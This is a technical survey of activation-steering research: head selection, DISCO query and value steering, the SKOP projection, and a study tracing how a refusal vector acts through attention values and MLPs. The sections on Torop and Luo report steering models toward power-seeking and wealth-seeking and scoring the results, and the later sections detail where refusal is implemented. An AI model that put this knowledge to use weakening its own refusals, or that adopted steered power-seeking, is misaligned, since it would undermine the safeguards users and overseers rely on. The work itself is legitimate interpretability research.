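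They tested steering toward less toxic answers, more negative film reviews and less sycophancy. Each cell gives the results for Mistral 7B, DeepSeek 7B and Llama 8B, in that order, and lower is better throughout.

| Method | Toxic answers (%) | Positive reviews (%) | Sycophancy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 23.7 / 24.1 / 13.2 | 63.0 / 65.8 / 67.5 | 66.5 / 57.0 / 80.9 |
| Difference in means, every layer | 6.0 / 4.2 / 2.8 | 25.4 / 36.5 / 31.8 | 61.5 / 41.5 / 82.5 |
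| Heads with the best probes | 10.2 / 33.2 / 14.5 | 44.4 / 20.2 / 18.5 | 58.5 / 37.4 / 82.1 |
| *Steering at the Source* | 7.5 / 1.6 / 11.5 | 55.2 / 45.0 / 51.8 | 68.0 / 53.4 / 80.2 |
| LocUS | 2.0 / 2.6 / 2.0 | 0.9 / 0.7 / 11.9 | 52.0 / 14.9 / 83.8 |

LocUS had the largest effect in seven of the nine cases, and no method meaningfully reduced sycophancy in Llama. Most of the improvement came from the choice of heads. Also restricting steering to the 20 directions improved the target score in only five of the nine cases, though it preserved slightly more MMLU accuracy in six.

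Steering the selected heads reduced fluency. MMLU never fell by more than 0.6 points, but perplexity on Wikipedia text rose in every case, from 7.2 to 8.2 in the mildest and from 10.7 to 20.4 in the worst. The rules for choosing the strength allowed perplexity to double. Steering every layer raised it much less, perhaps because Tallini and colleagues did not try large enough strengths. On DeepSeek 67B, the strength chosen for steering every layer on sycophancy was 4, the highest in any of their results, yet MMLU was unchanged and perplexity rose only from 5.8 to 6.0.

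The sentiment result is also less surprising than its size suggests, because LocUS makes the model more likely to use words such as "terrible", and a sentiment classifier relies on much the same words. Tallini and colleagues acknowledge that the method applies only to properties that show in vocabulary.

### Causal against probe-based ranking

Sankaranarayanan and colleagues came closest to a like-for-like test, because they used the same edits, strengths and numbers of heads for every ranking. With difference-in-means vectors, ranking heads by activation patching gave a higher average than ranking them by probes in eight of nine combinations of model and behaviour. The probes were at a disadvantage, though, because 50 pairs give only 100 examples, while Li and colleagues had thousands. Holding out a fifth of them leaves 20 examples to measure each probe's accuracy, so many of a model's heads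 must tie.

The comparison in COMPASS exaggerates the harm from steering probe-chosen heads. Steering them often left accuracy far below the unsteered model's, but a weak enough push would have left the model almost unchanged. Even the lowest strength tried, eight standard deviations, was evidently too strong for these heads. LocUS beat probe-chosen heads in eight of nine cases with the same number of heads, but it scaled its pushes differently.

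Other experiments support the same ordering less directly. *ChainSearch* (2026) chose heads by how well their activations separated correct from incorrect reasoning, and found no consistent advantage over random heads. In *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026), steering between one and twelve heads found by patching made vision-language models better at judging spatial relations, while steering equal numbers of random heads gave no reliable gain. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time* (2026) also found that steering worked better on heads chosen by their estimated effect on the output than on random ones. Causal ranking seems better than probe ranking, at least for adding a difference in means to a small share of the heads, but its advantage over a well-trained set of probes is still uncertain.

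Ranking heads one at a time can miss the best set because the effects of different heads may overlap. Suppose heads A and B each raise the probability of the right answer by 0.40, but together raise it by only 0.42. If head C adds 0.10 to the effect of either one, pairing C with A or B raises the probability by 0.50, even though C ranks last individually. *Multi-component Causal Tracing in Large Language Models* (2026) selected heads jointly in tests of gender bias and found sets with larger effects than the individually best heads, in every model and at every set size tested.

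### Whether a behaviour is located in the heads that steer it

A small set of effective heads shows where an edit can work. Showing that the behaviour is located there would also require evidence that the model normally depends on those heads and that other heads could not do the same job. The random heads that steered Qwen are evidence against the second condition, as are the random sets in Wang and Veitch's experiments.

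Removing heads tests the first condition, and the result can depend on whether the model reasons before answering. In *Matching Object or Relation?* (2026), zeroing the three most influential heads of Gemma 4 26B reduced the accuracy of its direct answers on a visual matching task to chance. With the same heads zeroed, the model was right 100% of the time when it wrote out its reasoning first, so the heads were necessary for answering directly but not for solving the task.

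A model's behaviour can also depend on many heads together. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) removed groups of heads that favour a model's prior knowledge over what an image shows. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed many answers, and 85.5% of these would not have changed if only one of the heads had been removed. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

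The prompt also affects which heads are selected. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) selected one head for the "front" arrangement of the evidence and twelve other heads for the "back" arrangement.

Even a head that is both necessary and effective may only pass on what earlier layers computed. Patching replaces the head's output, which depends on everything before it, so a large effect doesn't show that the head's own weights implement the ability. *Weight Patching* (2026) makes this objection and proposes swapping weights instead of activations between models.

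Causal scores can be nearly useless for choosing where to edit a model's factual knowledge. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) compared the layers where restoring activations best recovered a fact with the layers where changing the weights best rewrote it. After accounting for the choice of layer, the restoration effect explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. Causal scores may work better for choosing where to steer, because the patching used to compute them changes activations, as steering does, rather than weights.

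*Steering at the Source* gives the best evidence for locating a behaviour in particular heads, since adding to its persona heads strengthened a persona and removing them weakened it. But even this localisation was less clear in the larger models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 30B, where such heads appeared in several layers instead of one.

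## Steering queries, keys and values inside a head

The head edits described so far change a head's output after the head has computed its attention weights. The DISCO method of Torop and colleagues edits the vectors the head uses to compute that output. At each chosen head, it adds a difference-in-means vector to the query, the value or both, at every token.

### What each edit does to the head's output

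A head gives token i a weight wᵢ proportional to exp(sᵢ), where sᵢ = q·kᵢ/√128 is the token's *score*, and outputs Σ wᵢuᵢ.

Adding αv to every value shifts the head output by αv, because the attention weights sum to one. Value steering therefore has the same form as Inference-Time Intervention, but the two methods add different vectors. Value steering gets its vector by comparing the last token's values in the two groups of texts, whereas Inference-Time Intervention compares head outputs, which are weighted averages of the values of all the tokens the head attends to.

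Adding αr to the query changes the score of token i by α r·kᵢ/√128. Tokens whose keys point along r gain weight at the expense of the others. For any two tokens i and j, the ratio of their weights becomes

(wᵢ/wⱼ) · exp(α r·(kᵢ − kⱼ)/√128).

The edit's effect on the ratio depends on the difference between the two keys along r, so if they are equally far along r, the ratio stays the same however large α is.

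Adding αg to every key changes every score by the same amount, α q·g/√128. This multiplies every exp(sᵢ) by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are scaled to sum to one, so the attention weights don't change. The table shows how equal and unequal score changes affect two tokens with scores of 2 and 1.

| Edit | Scores | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2, 1 | 0.73, 0.27 |
| Key edit that adds 0.5 to both scores | 2.5, 1.5 | 0.73, 0.27 |
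| Query edit that adds 1 to the first score only | 3, 1 | 0.88, 0.12 |

Torop and colleagues conclude that keys are useless for steering and leave them out of their experiments. Yet a simple classifier could detect the behaviours they studied from a larger share of keys than of head outputs. If the derivation holds, keys are an extreme case of a site where a property can be detected but adding a constant vector has no effect.

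### Rotary position encoding breaks the result for keys

Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür (2023), in *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention*, had proved the same result for a constant that some models learn to add to every key. To test this, they replaced these key constants with random numbers throughout RoBERTa-large, an older language model. Its accuracy at classifying the sentiment of film reviews stayed at 96.4%. Replacing the query constants in the same way lowered accuracy to 70.1%, and replacing the value constants lowered it to 49.1%, which is no better than guessing.

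RoBERTa adds position information to its token vectors before the first layer. Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 use *rotary position encoding* instead, which rotates every query and key by angles proportional to the token's position just before comparing them. If Rₜ is the rotation at position t, the score that a query at position t gives to token i is

(Rₜq)·(Rᵢkᵢ)/√128.

Rotating two vectors by the same angle doesn't change their dot product, so the score depends on the distance between the tokens and not on their absolute positions.

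Torop and colleagues leave these rotations out of their formulas and say that their arguments extend to them with minor changes. This is true for values, which the model doesn't rotate, and for queries, where the rotated keys replace the original ones, but not for a vector g added to every key before the rotation. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) point out in *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* that the score then changes by (Rₜq)·(Rᵢg)/√128, which differs from token to token.

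Suppose keys have two coordinates and the rotation is 60 degrees per position. Let g point the same way as q and be long enough to add 1 to the current token's score. The previous token's score then rises by cos 60° = 0.5, and the score of the token before that falls by 0.5. If the previous token had a score of 2 and the current token had a score of 1, their scores become 2.5 and 2, and their weights change from 0.73 and 0.27 to 0.62 and 0.38.

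A real model rotates different pairs of coordinates at different speeds, which makes the pattern over distance more complicated, but for a given query the pattern still depends only on distance, not on the other tokens' content. *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models Trained on Synthetic Spatial-Relation Data* (2026) finds the same leftover term for a constant in the keys, and *LLM Biases* (2026) notes that rotary encoding has no general preference for near or distant tokens. A constant key edit could therefore shift attention towards either, depending on the query.

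The DISCO algorithm adds its vectors right after the model computes queries and values. A key vector added at the same point would come before the rotation and change attention, so the proof doesn't justify leaving out keys for these models. Leaving them out may still have been reasonable, since nobody has shown that this change would be useful for steering.

The cancellation also requires every key to shift equally. Steering only the generated tokens leaves the prompt's keys unchanged, and editing the stored keys of chosen tokens shifts only some scores. Both methods can change attention even without rotary encoding.

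### One strength or two

Another way to reach queries and values is to edit the attention input z, from which a layer computes both. Torop and colleagues call this *communication steering*, because attention is the part of a layer where tokens exchange information. If d is the difference in means of the attention inputs and W_q is the matrix that produces a head's queries, then

W_q(z + αd) = q + αW_q d.

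The vector W_q d is also the difference in means of the queries, because averaging and multiplying by W_q give the same result in either order. The same holds for the values. Steering the attention input with strength α is therefore the same as steering the query and value of every head in the layer with strength α, if the shift in the keys cancels. With rotary encoding, the keys add a position-dependent change, so the equivalence is only approximate.

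DISCO lets the user set separate strengths for queries and values and leave out some heads. To see whether queries and values need different strengths, Torop and colleagues steered all of them and increased the strength until a judge model rated more than 3% of the answers ungrammatical or incoherent. Values and attention inputs reached this limit at similar strengths. Queries reached it at strengths three to eight times larger, in both models and on every behaviour tested.

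Because of the equivalence, the same α makes the same edit to the query in both methods, so their strengths are directly comparable. When the query and value edits share one strength, the value edit starts to damage the text while the query edit is still weak. This is probably because a value edit can move the head's output any distance, while after a query edit the output is still a weighted average of the existing values.

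For example, the best strength for making Llama more likely to accept changes to its goals was 0.21 when steering attention inputs. With separate strengths, the best value for queries was 1.49, about seven times as high, while the best for values was slightly lower, at 0.17.

A vector added to the residual stream also changes the queries, keys and values that later layers compute, but a refusal vector's effect depends very little on the changes to queries and keys.

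### Ten sites compared

Torop and colleagues compared their three variants with seven other choices of where to steer in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They used difference-in-means vectors at every site and tuned the strength separately for each. For whole-layer sites, they tried steering all layers together and steering only the layer that best separated the two groups. For heads, they tried different numbers of the most accurate ones.

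The behaviours were seeking power, seeking wealth, truthfulness and *corrigibility*, which here means willingness to accept a change of goals, even one that would make the model less helpful or honest. GPT-4o scored answers from 1 (rejects the behaviour) to 4 (fully embraces it). The table gives the scores after steering to strengthen each behaviour, and the share of open-ended TruthfulQA answers that were both true and informative. Each cell gives Llama's result, then Gemma's.

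| Site | Power | Corrigibility | Wealth | True and informative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 1.83 / 1.62 | 1.94 / 1.56 | 1.71 / 1.56 | 46.1% / 67.5% |
| Residual stream after the layer | 2.49 / 2.57 | 2.78 / 2.45 | 2.11 / 2.09 | 77.0% / 79.4% |
| Residual stream after attention | 2.25 / 2.20 | 2.96 / 2.33 | 1.98 / 1.96 | 74.9% / 78.6% |
| Head outputs | 2.62 / 2.27 | 2.59 / 1.87 | 2.14 / 1.87 | 67.1% / 67.5% |
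| Attention output | 2.62 / 2.30 | 2.60 / 2.54 | 1.93 / 1.88 | 67.1% / 68.3% |
| MLP input | 1.80 / 1.59 | 1.94 / 1.66 | 1.69 / 1.61 | 58.8% / 67.1% |
| MLP output | 2.15 / 2.08 | 2.52 / 2.34 | 1.71 / 1.71 | 71.8% / 79.4% |
| Attention input | 2.91 / 2.61 | 2.99 / 3.03 | 2.25 / 1.94 | 82.3% / 90.5% |
| Queries | 2.54 / 1.73 | 3.29 / 2.66 | 2.05 / 1.66 | 65.8% / 75.7% |
| Values | 2.98 / 2.57 | 2.93 / 3.17 | 2.43 / 2.25 | 83.1% / 82.7% |
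| Queries and values | 3.11 / 2.70 | 3.49 / 3.61 | 2.47 / 2.13 | 80.7% / 86.4% |

Torop and colleagues also suppressed the first three behaviours and gave each model a multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, making 16 tests in all. A DISCO variant did best in 13 of them. Steering queries and values together beat all seven other sites in 12 of the 16, so having three variants, and therefore three chances to win each test, explains little of DISCO's success. The three tests that no DISCO variant won were all on Gemma, where the MLP output was best for suppressing power-seeking, the attention output for suppressing wealth-seeking and the attention input for open-ended truthfulness.

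Some of the wins are too small to mean much. On open-ended truthfulness in Llama, steering the values beat steering the attention input by 0.8 points, or about two of the 243 test questions. The largest gap, on corrigibility in Gemma, is much more reliable. The combined edit scored 3.61 and steering the attention input scored 3.03, a 19% difference that is several times the statistical error.

The attention input was the best of the seven other sites in 10 of the 16 tests, although researchers had rarely steered it before. In all 16 tests, it worked best when steered at every layer. Much of DISCO's advantage over steering the residual stream therefore comes from steering the attention input, and using separate strengths adds a smaller improvement.

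Steering MLP inputs had by far the weakest effect, barely changing any score except Llama's open-ended truthfulness. Torop and colleagues don't explain why. Steering may still work through the MLP, because the vector that Sinii and colleagues trained kept much of its effect in Qwen when it skipped attention, though it also stayed in the residual stream.

The attention output is the sum of the mapped head outputs, so its difference in means is the sum of theirs, and steering all heads at one strength is the same as steering the attention output at that strength. This equivalence provides a check on the rows for head outputs and the attention output. On open-ended truthfulness in Llama, the search selected all 1,024 heads at a strength of 1.0 and the attention output of every layer at 1.05, and both gave 67.1%.

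Steering queries helped most when the prompt contained the answer. On multiple-choice TruthfulQA, steering queries alone gave 84.4% in Llama and 86.8% in Gemma, compared with 79.0% and 86.0% for values. Torop and colleagues suggest this is because the prompt lists both answers, so a change in attention can favour the right one. Steering values worked better for open-ended answers, where there is less for attention to select.

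The open-ended gains are due more to fewer non-answers than to greater truthfulness. The prompt told the models to reply "I have no comment" unless they were certain, and only 65.0% of unsteered Llama's answers were informative. Steering values raised this to 96.7%, while the share of true answers rose from 80.7% to 85.2%.

### Query steering can divert attention from the question

The 3% limit on degraded answers covers only ungrammatical or incoherent text. A model can write fluently and still overlook what the prompt says. In *Don't Lose Focus*, Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026) steered Llama's queries towards seeking power while it solved grade-school maths problems. One problem gave the price of a pizza delivery as $15 and asked for the total with a tip. The steered model replied that it couldn't answer because the cost of the pizza was "not provided".

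On 100 such problems, query steering lowered accuracy from 75% to 53%. With steering, 11% of the answers wrongly claimed that information was missing, compared with none without it.

Luo and colleagues attribute such errors to *attention rerouting*. They define a head's *focus tokens* as the smallest set of tokens that together receive 80% of its attention, and call the rest *tail tokens*. In texts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 were focus tokens. They then steered the model towards power-seeking on ordinary prompts and measured the focus tokens' total attention weight at every head and generation step. In 31% of cases, this weight fell by at least 0.1.

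In the formula for query steering, a push r that is perpendicular to every difference between keys changes no difference between scores, so it has no effect. Making r fully perpendicular therefore cannot serve as a remedy. Luo and colleagues removed from r only the directions along which keys vary most, but removing enough to cover 20% of the variation already eliminated most of the steering effect.

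### A projection that protects the focus tokens

Their method, *SKOP*, blocks only the shifts between focus and tail tokens. It works as follows:

1. Run the unsteered model on 4,000 ordinary examples covering maths, instructions, common sense and reading, and find each head's focus and tail tokens.
2. For pairs of a focus token a and a tail token b, compute the key difference Δ = kₐ − k_b, and average ΔΔᵀ over the pairs to get a matrix M.
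3. Find the perpendicular directions along which these differences are largest (the leading eigenvectors of M), taking just enough of them to cover 90% of the total squared size.
4. Remove from the steering vector r its components along those directions.
5. Do this only at the 20% of heads with the highest risk score, rᵀMr/‖r‖². Steer all other heads with the original vector.

With a steering strength of λ, the average squared change in the gap between a focus token's score and a tail token's is λ²rᵀMr/128. The risk score therefore measures how much a steering vector of a given length changes these gaps.

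Suppose keys have two coordinates, with focus tokens at (5, 1) and (5, −1) and tail tokens at (0, 1) and (0, −1). Subtracting each tail key from each focus key gives four differences: (5, 0), (5, 2), (5, −2) and (5, 0). Their average squared size is 25 along the first coordinate and 2 along the second. The first coordinate accounts for 93% of the total, so SKOP removes that coordinate. The table gives the change in each token's score before dividing by √128.

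| Query push | Focus tokens | Tail tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Original, (−1, 1) | −4, −6 | +1, −1 |
| After projection, (0, 1) | +1, −1 | +1, −1 |

The original push moves attention from the focus tokens to the tail. The projected push still favours one token over the other within each group. If the tokens in each group start with equal scores, the group's total share of attention stays exactly the same.

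The formulas of Luo and colleagues also leave out rotary encoding. A push perpendicular to a key difference before the rotation may not be perpendicular to it afterwards, so a push applied before the rotation protects the focus tokens only approximately. SKOP still reduced the share of cases in which the focus tokens lost at least 0.1 of the attention from 31% to 10%.

### What the projection preserves

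The two right-hand columns of the next table show Llama's accuracy on ARC's science questions and GSM8K's maths problems, averaged over runs steered towards each of the four behaviours.

| Edit | Corrigibility | True and informative | ARC | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.94 | 46.1% | 66.3% | 75.2% |
| Residual stream | 2.79 | 76.8% | 25.0% | 14.0% |
| Attention input | 3.01 | 81.6% | 15.8% | 10.2% |
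| Queries | 3.22 | 66.1% | 34.2% | 22.5% |
| Queries, with SKOP | 3.19 | 65.9% | 65.0% | 66.6% |

SKOP kept nearly all of the effect of query steering and prevented most of the damage, while leaving steering on for maths problems. On the 100 problems with steering towards power-seeking, the judge scored SKOP's answers 2.43 for power-seeking, compared with 2.50 for ordinary query steering and 1.15 without steering. SKOP's accuracy on these problems was 70%.

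The comparison makes the other methods look worse than they would be in careful use, because Luo and colleagues steered every layer and chose the strength that maximised the behaviour, without limiting the damage. Weaker steering would have done less harm. SKOP also can't achieve more than steering queries can, and steering the attention input made Llama's answers true and informative much more often.

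The ability results for Gemma are similar. Query steering lowered GSM8K accuracy from 79.0% to 20.4%, while SKOP kept it at 66.4%. It is less clear how much of the steering effect SKOP preserved in Gemma, because Luo and colleagues report two different scores for ordinary query steering towards power-seeking, 1.93 and 2.61. SKOP scored 2.25, which is better than the first score but clearly worse than the second.

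Diverted attention should do more harm in long prompts, where a few relevant tokens share attention with thousands of others. Luo and colleagues tested Llama on finding a fact hidden in a long text while steering it to put its answers in quotation marks. The table gives the share of answers in quotation marks, then the share with the right fact.

| Edit | 1,000 tokens | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 tokens |
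|---|---|---|---|
| Attention input | 89.6% / 98.3% | 74.9% / 79.9% | 65.8% / 55.7% |
| Queries | 88.5% / 99.5% | 65.5% / 89.1% | 36.4% / 72.6% |
| Queries, with SKOP | 84.6% / 99.8% | 79.8% / 95.0% | 71.6% / 88.2% |

Without steering, the model still found the fact 97.8% of the time at 16,000 tokens. SKOP reduced the loss but didn't remove it. At that length, SKOP also produced more answers in quotation marks than ordinary query steering did, so in long texts rerouting may interfere with the steered behaviour as well as with the task.

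### The riskiest heads are also the most effective

Luo and colleagues tested the risk ranking by steering different groups of heads in Llama towards truthfulness at the same strength. Ability here means average accuracy on GSM8K and HellaSwag, a test of common sense.

| Heads steered | True and informative | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46.1% | 72.9% |
| All | 65.6% | 29.3% |
| Riskiest 20% only | 54.5% | 43.8% |
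| Other 80% only | 58.2% | 56.6% |
| All, with a shorter push at the riskiest 20% | 64.5% | 36.4% |
| All, with SKOP at the riskiest 20% | 64.1% | 62.6% |

Steering the riskiest fifth of the heads raised truthfulness by 8.4 points and lowered ability by 29.1 points. Steering the other four fifths raised truthfulness by 12.1 points and lowered ability by 16.3. Per head, steering the risky ones was nearly three times as effective but reduced ability about seven times as much. It also had a stronger effect on truthfulness, and did more damage, than steering an equal number of heads chosen by how well their queries separated true from false answers.

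Both effects arise because a query push works only by changing the gaps between attention scores. It does little good or harm at a head where it barely aligns with the differences between keys. A high risk score identifies heads where the push changes attention a lot. Classification accuracy measures whether the two groups' queries differ, but that difference may not affect attention.

In the fifth row of the table, Luo and colleagues shortened the push at the risky heads to the length it has after SKOP's projection but kept its original direction. Ability stayed low, so weakening the push isn't enough, and SKOP's benefit comes from the directions it removes.

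Ability was higher with SKOP (62.6%) than when the risky heads weren't steered (56.6%). This is hard to explain, because SKOP steers more heads. Some of the difference may be due to chance, since the GSM8K score is based on only 100 problems.

To find out which part of the push steers the model, Luo and colleagues split it in two and applied each part separately to the risky heads. The part that SKOP keeps produced 7.4 of the 8.4 points gained in truthfulness and lowered ability by 6.0 points. The part it removes produced only 1.7 points and lowered ability by 18.4. When they lengthened the removed part to match the one SKOP keeps, truthfulness rose by 6.2 points, but ability fell to 28.2%. Drawing attention away from the focus tokens can therefore change the behaviour too, but it reduces ability much more.

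Luo and colleagues suspect that the part that SKOP keeps works by shifting attention among the focus tokens, which already supply most of the head's output. They haven't tested this directly, and small shifts in attention among the tail tokens or between the two groups could also contribute.

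## How a refusal vector passes through attention

A vector added to a query can change a model's behaviour only by changing where the model attends. A vector added to the residual stream has more routes to the output, because it enters the queries, keys and values of every later head and the input of every later MLP. Luo and colleagues left residual-stream vectors out of their analysis for this reason. In an April 2026 case study, three researchers traced a refusal vector along all of these routes and found that very little of its effect depended on changes in attention.

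Refusal is a convenient test case because steering changes it strongly and stock phrases such as "I cannot" make it easy to count. The researchers computed the difference in mean activations between harmful and harmless requests and added it to every token at one middle layer. Most of the results below come from harmless requests that the models normally answer but refuse when steered.

### Patching a whole response

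Activation patching often compares two prompts with different answers. Here both runs read the same text, a request followed by a fixed response, and only one run has the vector added. Every activation in one run therefore has a counterpart at the same position in the other. The method has four steps:

1. Run the model on the text with and without the vector, and record the likeliest next token at each position in the response.
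2. Keep the positions where the two runs predict different tokens. In Gemma 2 2B, these were about 40,000 of 154,000.
3. At each of these positions, take the score of the steered run's token minus the score of the unsteered run's token.
4. For each connection between two components, estimate how much this difference would rise if that connection alone carried its steered activation. Average the estimates over the positions.

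A connection might lead from a head in layer 16 to the values of a head in layer 20. The residual stream is a sum, so patching can treat each connection separately by changing one component's contribution to a later input while keeping the others the same.

Testing every connection with its own run would take too long, so the researchers used a form of attribution patching that averages gradients over partly steered runs. The usual version relies on a single gradient, which misleads when an effect levels off. Suppose the score difference rises by 3 as steering goes from zero to half strength and then stays flat. The gradient at zero predicts a rise of 6 at full strength, and the gradient at full strength predicts no rise. Averaging the gradients at one eighth, three eighths, five eighths and seven eighths of full strength gives (6 + 6 + 0 + 0)/4 = 3, which matches the actual rise.

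### A tenth of the connections

They then let only the highest-scoring connections carry steered activations, and added more connections until the set recovered 85% of the vector's effect on the scores.

| Model | Steered layer | Connections after it | Needed for 85% of the effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 15 of 26 | 8,790 | 900 (10%) |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 12 of 28 | 124,441 | 13,500 (11%) |
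| Qwen 3 8B | 20 of 36 | 195,865 | 16,100 (8%) |

In Llama, a random set twice as large recovered little of the effect. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) reports that the mechanism was less concentrated in four models, where 28 to 48% of the attention and MLP components kept 88 to 101% of the steering effect. The two results are compatible because a component counts in full even if only a few of its connections matter.

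The next table shows where the connections lead. Each cell gives a destination's share of all connections, then its share of the strongest ones (the top 100 in Gemma, 1,000 in Llama and 1,500 in Qwen).

| Destination | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries | 46% / 0% | 58% / 6% | 65% / 5% |
| Keys | 23% / 0% | 19% / 2% | 16% / 1% |
| Values | 23% / 16% | 19% / 32% | 16% / 24% |
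| MLPs | 7% / 50% | 3% / 53% | 2% / 56% |
| Final token scores | 1% / 34% | 0.3% / 8% | 0.3% / 14% |

About half of the strongest connections lead to MLPs. Most of those that lead to attention go to values, although queries have two to four times as many connections overall. Values have a slight advantage in this comparison because several heads share each value in these models. But heads share keys in the same way, and keys hardly appear among the strongest connections, so sharing can't explain why values are so common there.

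In Gemma and Llama, the researchers trained two more refusal vectors at the same layer, one to make the desired responses more likely and the other to make them more likely relative to undesired ones. The three vectors pointed in different directions, with pairwise cosine similarities of 0.10 to 0.42. But they relied on largely the same connections, and a set of connections found with one vector recovered most of the effect of another.

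Vectors with low cosine similarity can have similar effects if later components ignore the coordinates in which they differ. For example, (1, 1) and (1, −1) are perpendicular, but a component that uses only the first coordinate responds to both in the same way. The refusal vectors were not fully interchangeable, however, since one late head in Gemma turned the difference-in-means vector and one of the trained vectors into words related to harm, but not the other trained vector.

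### What a head makes of the vector

A head's output contains a part that comes directly from the steering vector. To isolate it at a later layer, let αs be the added vector and xᵢ everything else in token i's residual stream. Before attention, the layer divides the stream by its root mean square rᵢ, a measure of its size, and multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight. If γ holds these weights and ⊙ means coordinate-by-coordinate multiplication, the attention input is

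(xᵢ + αs) ⊙ γ / rᵢ.

The head multiplies this by its value matrix V, averages over tokens with the attention weights wᵢ, and maps the result back to the stream with its output matrix O. Separating the two terms gives

Σ (wᵢ/rᵢ)(xᵢ ⊙ γ)VO + α(Σ wᵢ/rᵢ)(s ⊙ γ)VO.

The second term is the steering vector's direct contribution. Its direction, (s ⊙ γ)VO, is the same for every prompt and token. The researchers call this the head's *steering value vector*. Sinii and colleagues had derived a similar constant shift for their reasoning vectors, but left out the rescaling.

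With rescaling, attention can change the length of the vector's direct contribution to a head's output, but not its direction. Suppose α = 8 and a head attends to two tokens whose streams have sizes of 2 and 4. With attention weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the multiplier is 8 × (0.75/2 + 0.25/4) = 3.5. With the weights swapped, it is 2.5.

Rescaling also limits how much the steering vector contributes. Suppose s has a size of 1, x has a size of 2, and the two are perpendicular. For a single token, the multiplier on the steering part is α/√(4 + α²), which rises from 0.45 at α = 1 to 0.89 at α = 4 and can never exceed 1. Over the same range, the multiplier on the original content falls from 0.45 to 0.22. Each further increase in α therefore adds less steering through the values and shrinks the contribution from the prompt. Gemma 2 rescales the attention output a second time, which adds another set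 of learned weights to the formula but leaves the direction constant.

To interpret the steering value vectors, the researchers checked which tokens' scores each one would raise most. Llama's original refusal vector gave mostly tokens unrelated to refusal, including "istan", "Raymond" and "slang". After passing through the value and output matrices of one head in layer 15, the same vector gave "forbidden", "prohibited" and "cannot". Other heads gave less clear results, and the published figures show only selected tokens. The full list for one head in layer 12 starts with "reading", "Reading" and "Wein", and includes "warning" only further down.

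Some heads weakened the steering effect. One in layer 17 of Gemma turned the vector into the opposite of words related to harm, and its overall contribution was negative. This head resembles the counterweight neurons that Ahmad and colleagues found.

### Freezing attention

The connection scores are estimates, so the researchers also tested each route while the model wrote its own responses. To freeze attention, they ran the model on the text so far without steering and saved every attention weight. They then ran it with steering, substituted the saved weights at every layer after the vector's, and took the most likely next token. They repeated both runs for each new token.

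They froze the values in the same way. In two further tests, they subtracted the rescaled vector from the inputs to all values in one and from the inputs to all MLPs in the other, and left the steered run's other activations alone. These tests remove only the vector's direct effect and leave any changes that earlier components have already made.

The table shows the share of harmless requests that the models still answered when steered to refuse, so a higher figure means steering worked less well. Without steering, they answered at least 99%. The last column gives the average loss in percentage points across all three models, over both this test and one that steered in the opposite direction.

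| Change to the steered run | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.2 3B | Qwen 3 8B | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 3% | 2% | |
| Attention weights frozen | 3% | 14% | 7% | 8.83 |
| Values frozen | 57% | 99% | 49% | 64.00 |
| Vector removed from value inputs | 35% | 89% | 19% | 47.00 |
| Vector removed from MLP inputs | 29% | 53% | 62% | 45.17 |

Freezing every attention weight barely weakened the steering in Gemma. In Llama it weakened the steering by 11 points in one direction and 15 in the other, so the attention weights played some part there. Removing the vector from the value inputs caused 73% as much loss as freezing the values completely, which suggests that most of the effect through the values comes directly from the vector. The losses from the value and MLP routes can't be added, because a head's output also changes the input to later MLPs.

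The 8.83 points from the freezing test may understate how much attention weights matter for continuing a refusal. The unsteered run reads what the steered model has already written, so once a response begins "I cannot", the saved attention weights reflect a refusal under way. Still, applying the same procedure to values did far more damage, so the difference between the two routes remains large.

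### Thinning the vector

The researchers also tried setting most of the vector's coordinates to zero, choosing those with the weakest average gradients, where a small change would affect the scores least. This can keep small coordinates and remove larger ones. For example, a coordinate of 0.5 with a gradient of 2 contributes 1, while a coordinate of 4 with a gradient of 0.1 contributes only 0.4.

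This method can remove about 85% of the coordinates in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama while keeping most of the steering effect. The table again shows the share of harmless requests answered, and compares this method with removing the smallest coordinates or random ones.

| Model | Coordinates removed | Weakest gradients | Smallest | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 83.7% | 0.5% | 2.5% | 87.5% |
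| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.2% | 3.5% | 66.0% | 96.5% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 87.8% | 0.0% | 7.5% | 95.0% |

In Llama, a well-chosen set of about 117 of the refusal vector's 3,072 coordinates was enough to preserve most of its steering effect. The refusal signal seems to be spread redundantly over many coordinates, including ones outside this set, because removing about 40% of the coordinates at random also left most of the effect intact. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* found that effective steering needed about half of the coordinates, so the minimum evidently depends on the model and on how the coordinates are selected.

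In Gemma, Llama and Qwen, the thinned vector raised perplexity on a collection of general text more than the full vector did. In Gemma, perplexity rose from 12.8 to 17.6 with the full vector and to 20.1 with 83.7% of the vector's coordinates removed.

### Why steering queries can still work

These results can be consistent with Torop and colleagues' finding that steering both queries and values usually worked better than steering values alone. The freezing test shows which routes one particular vector uses, whereas Torop and colleagues tested what steering can achieve through the queries when they are given their own vector and strength.

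A vector in the residual stream does push the queries. If one ignores rescaling and rotary position encoding, it adds some vector αr to a head's query q and some vector αg to every key kᵢ. Before division by the usual constant, token i's score becomes

(q + αr)·(kᵢ + αg) = q·kᵢ + αr·kᵢ + (αq·g + α²r·g).

The bracket is the same for every token, so it cancels. The remaining change, αr·kᵢ, is the same change that adding αr to the query would produce. The refusal vector therefore performs a kind of query steering at every later head, but it was chosen for its overall effect at one layer, and r is only a by-product of that choice. Torop and colleagues instead computed a separate query vector for each head they steered.

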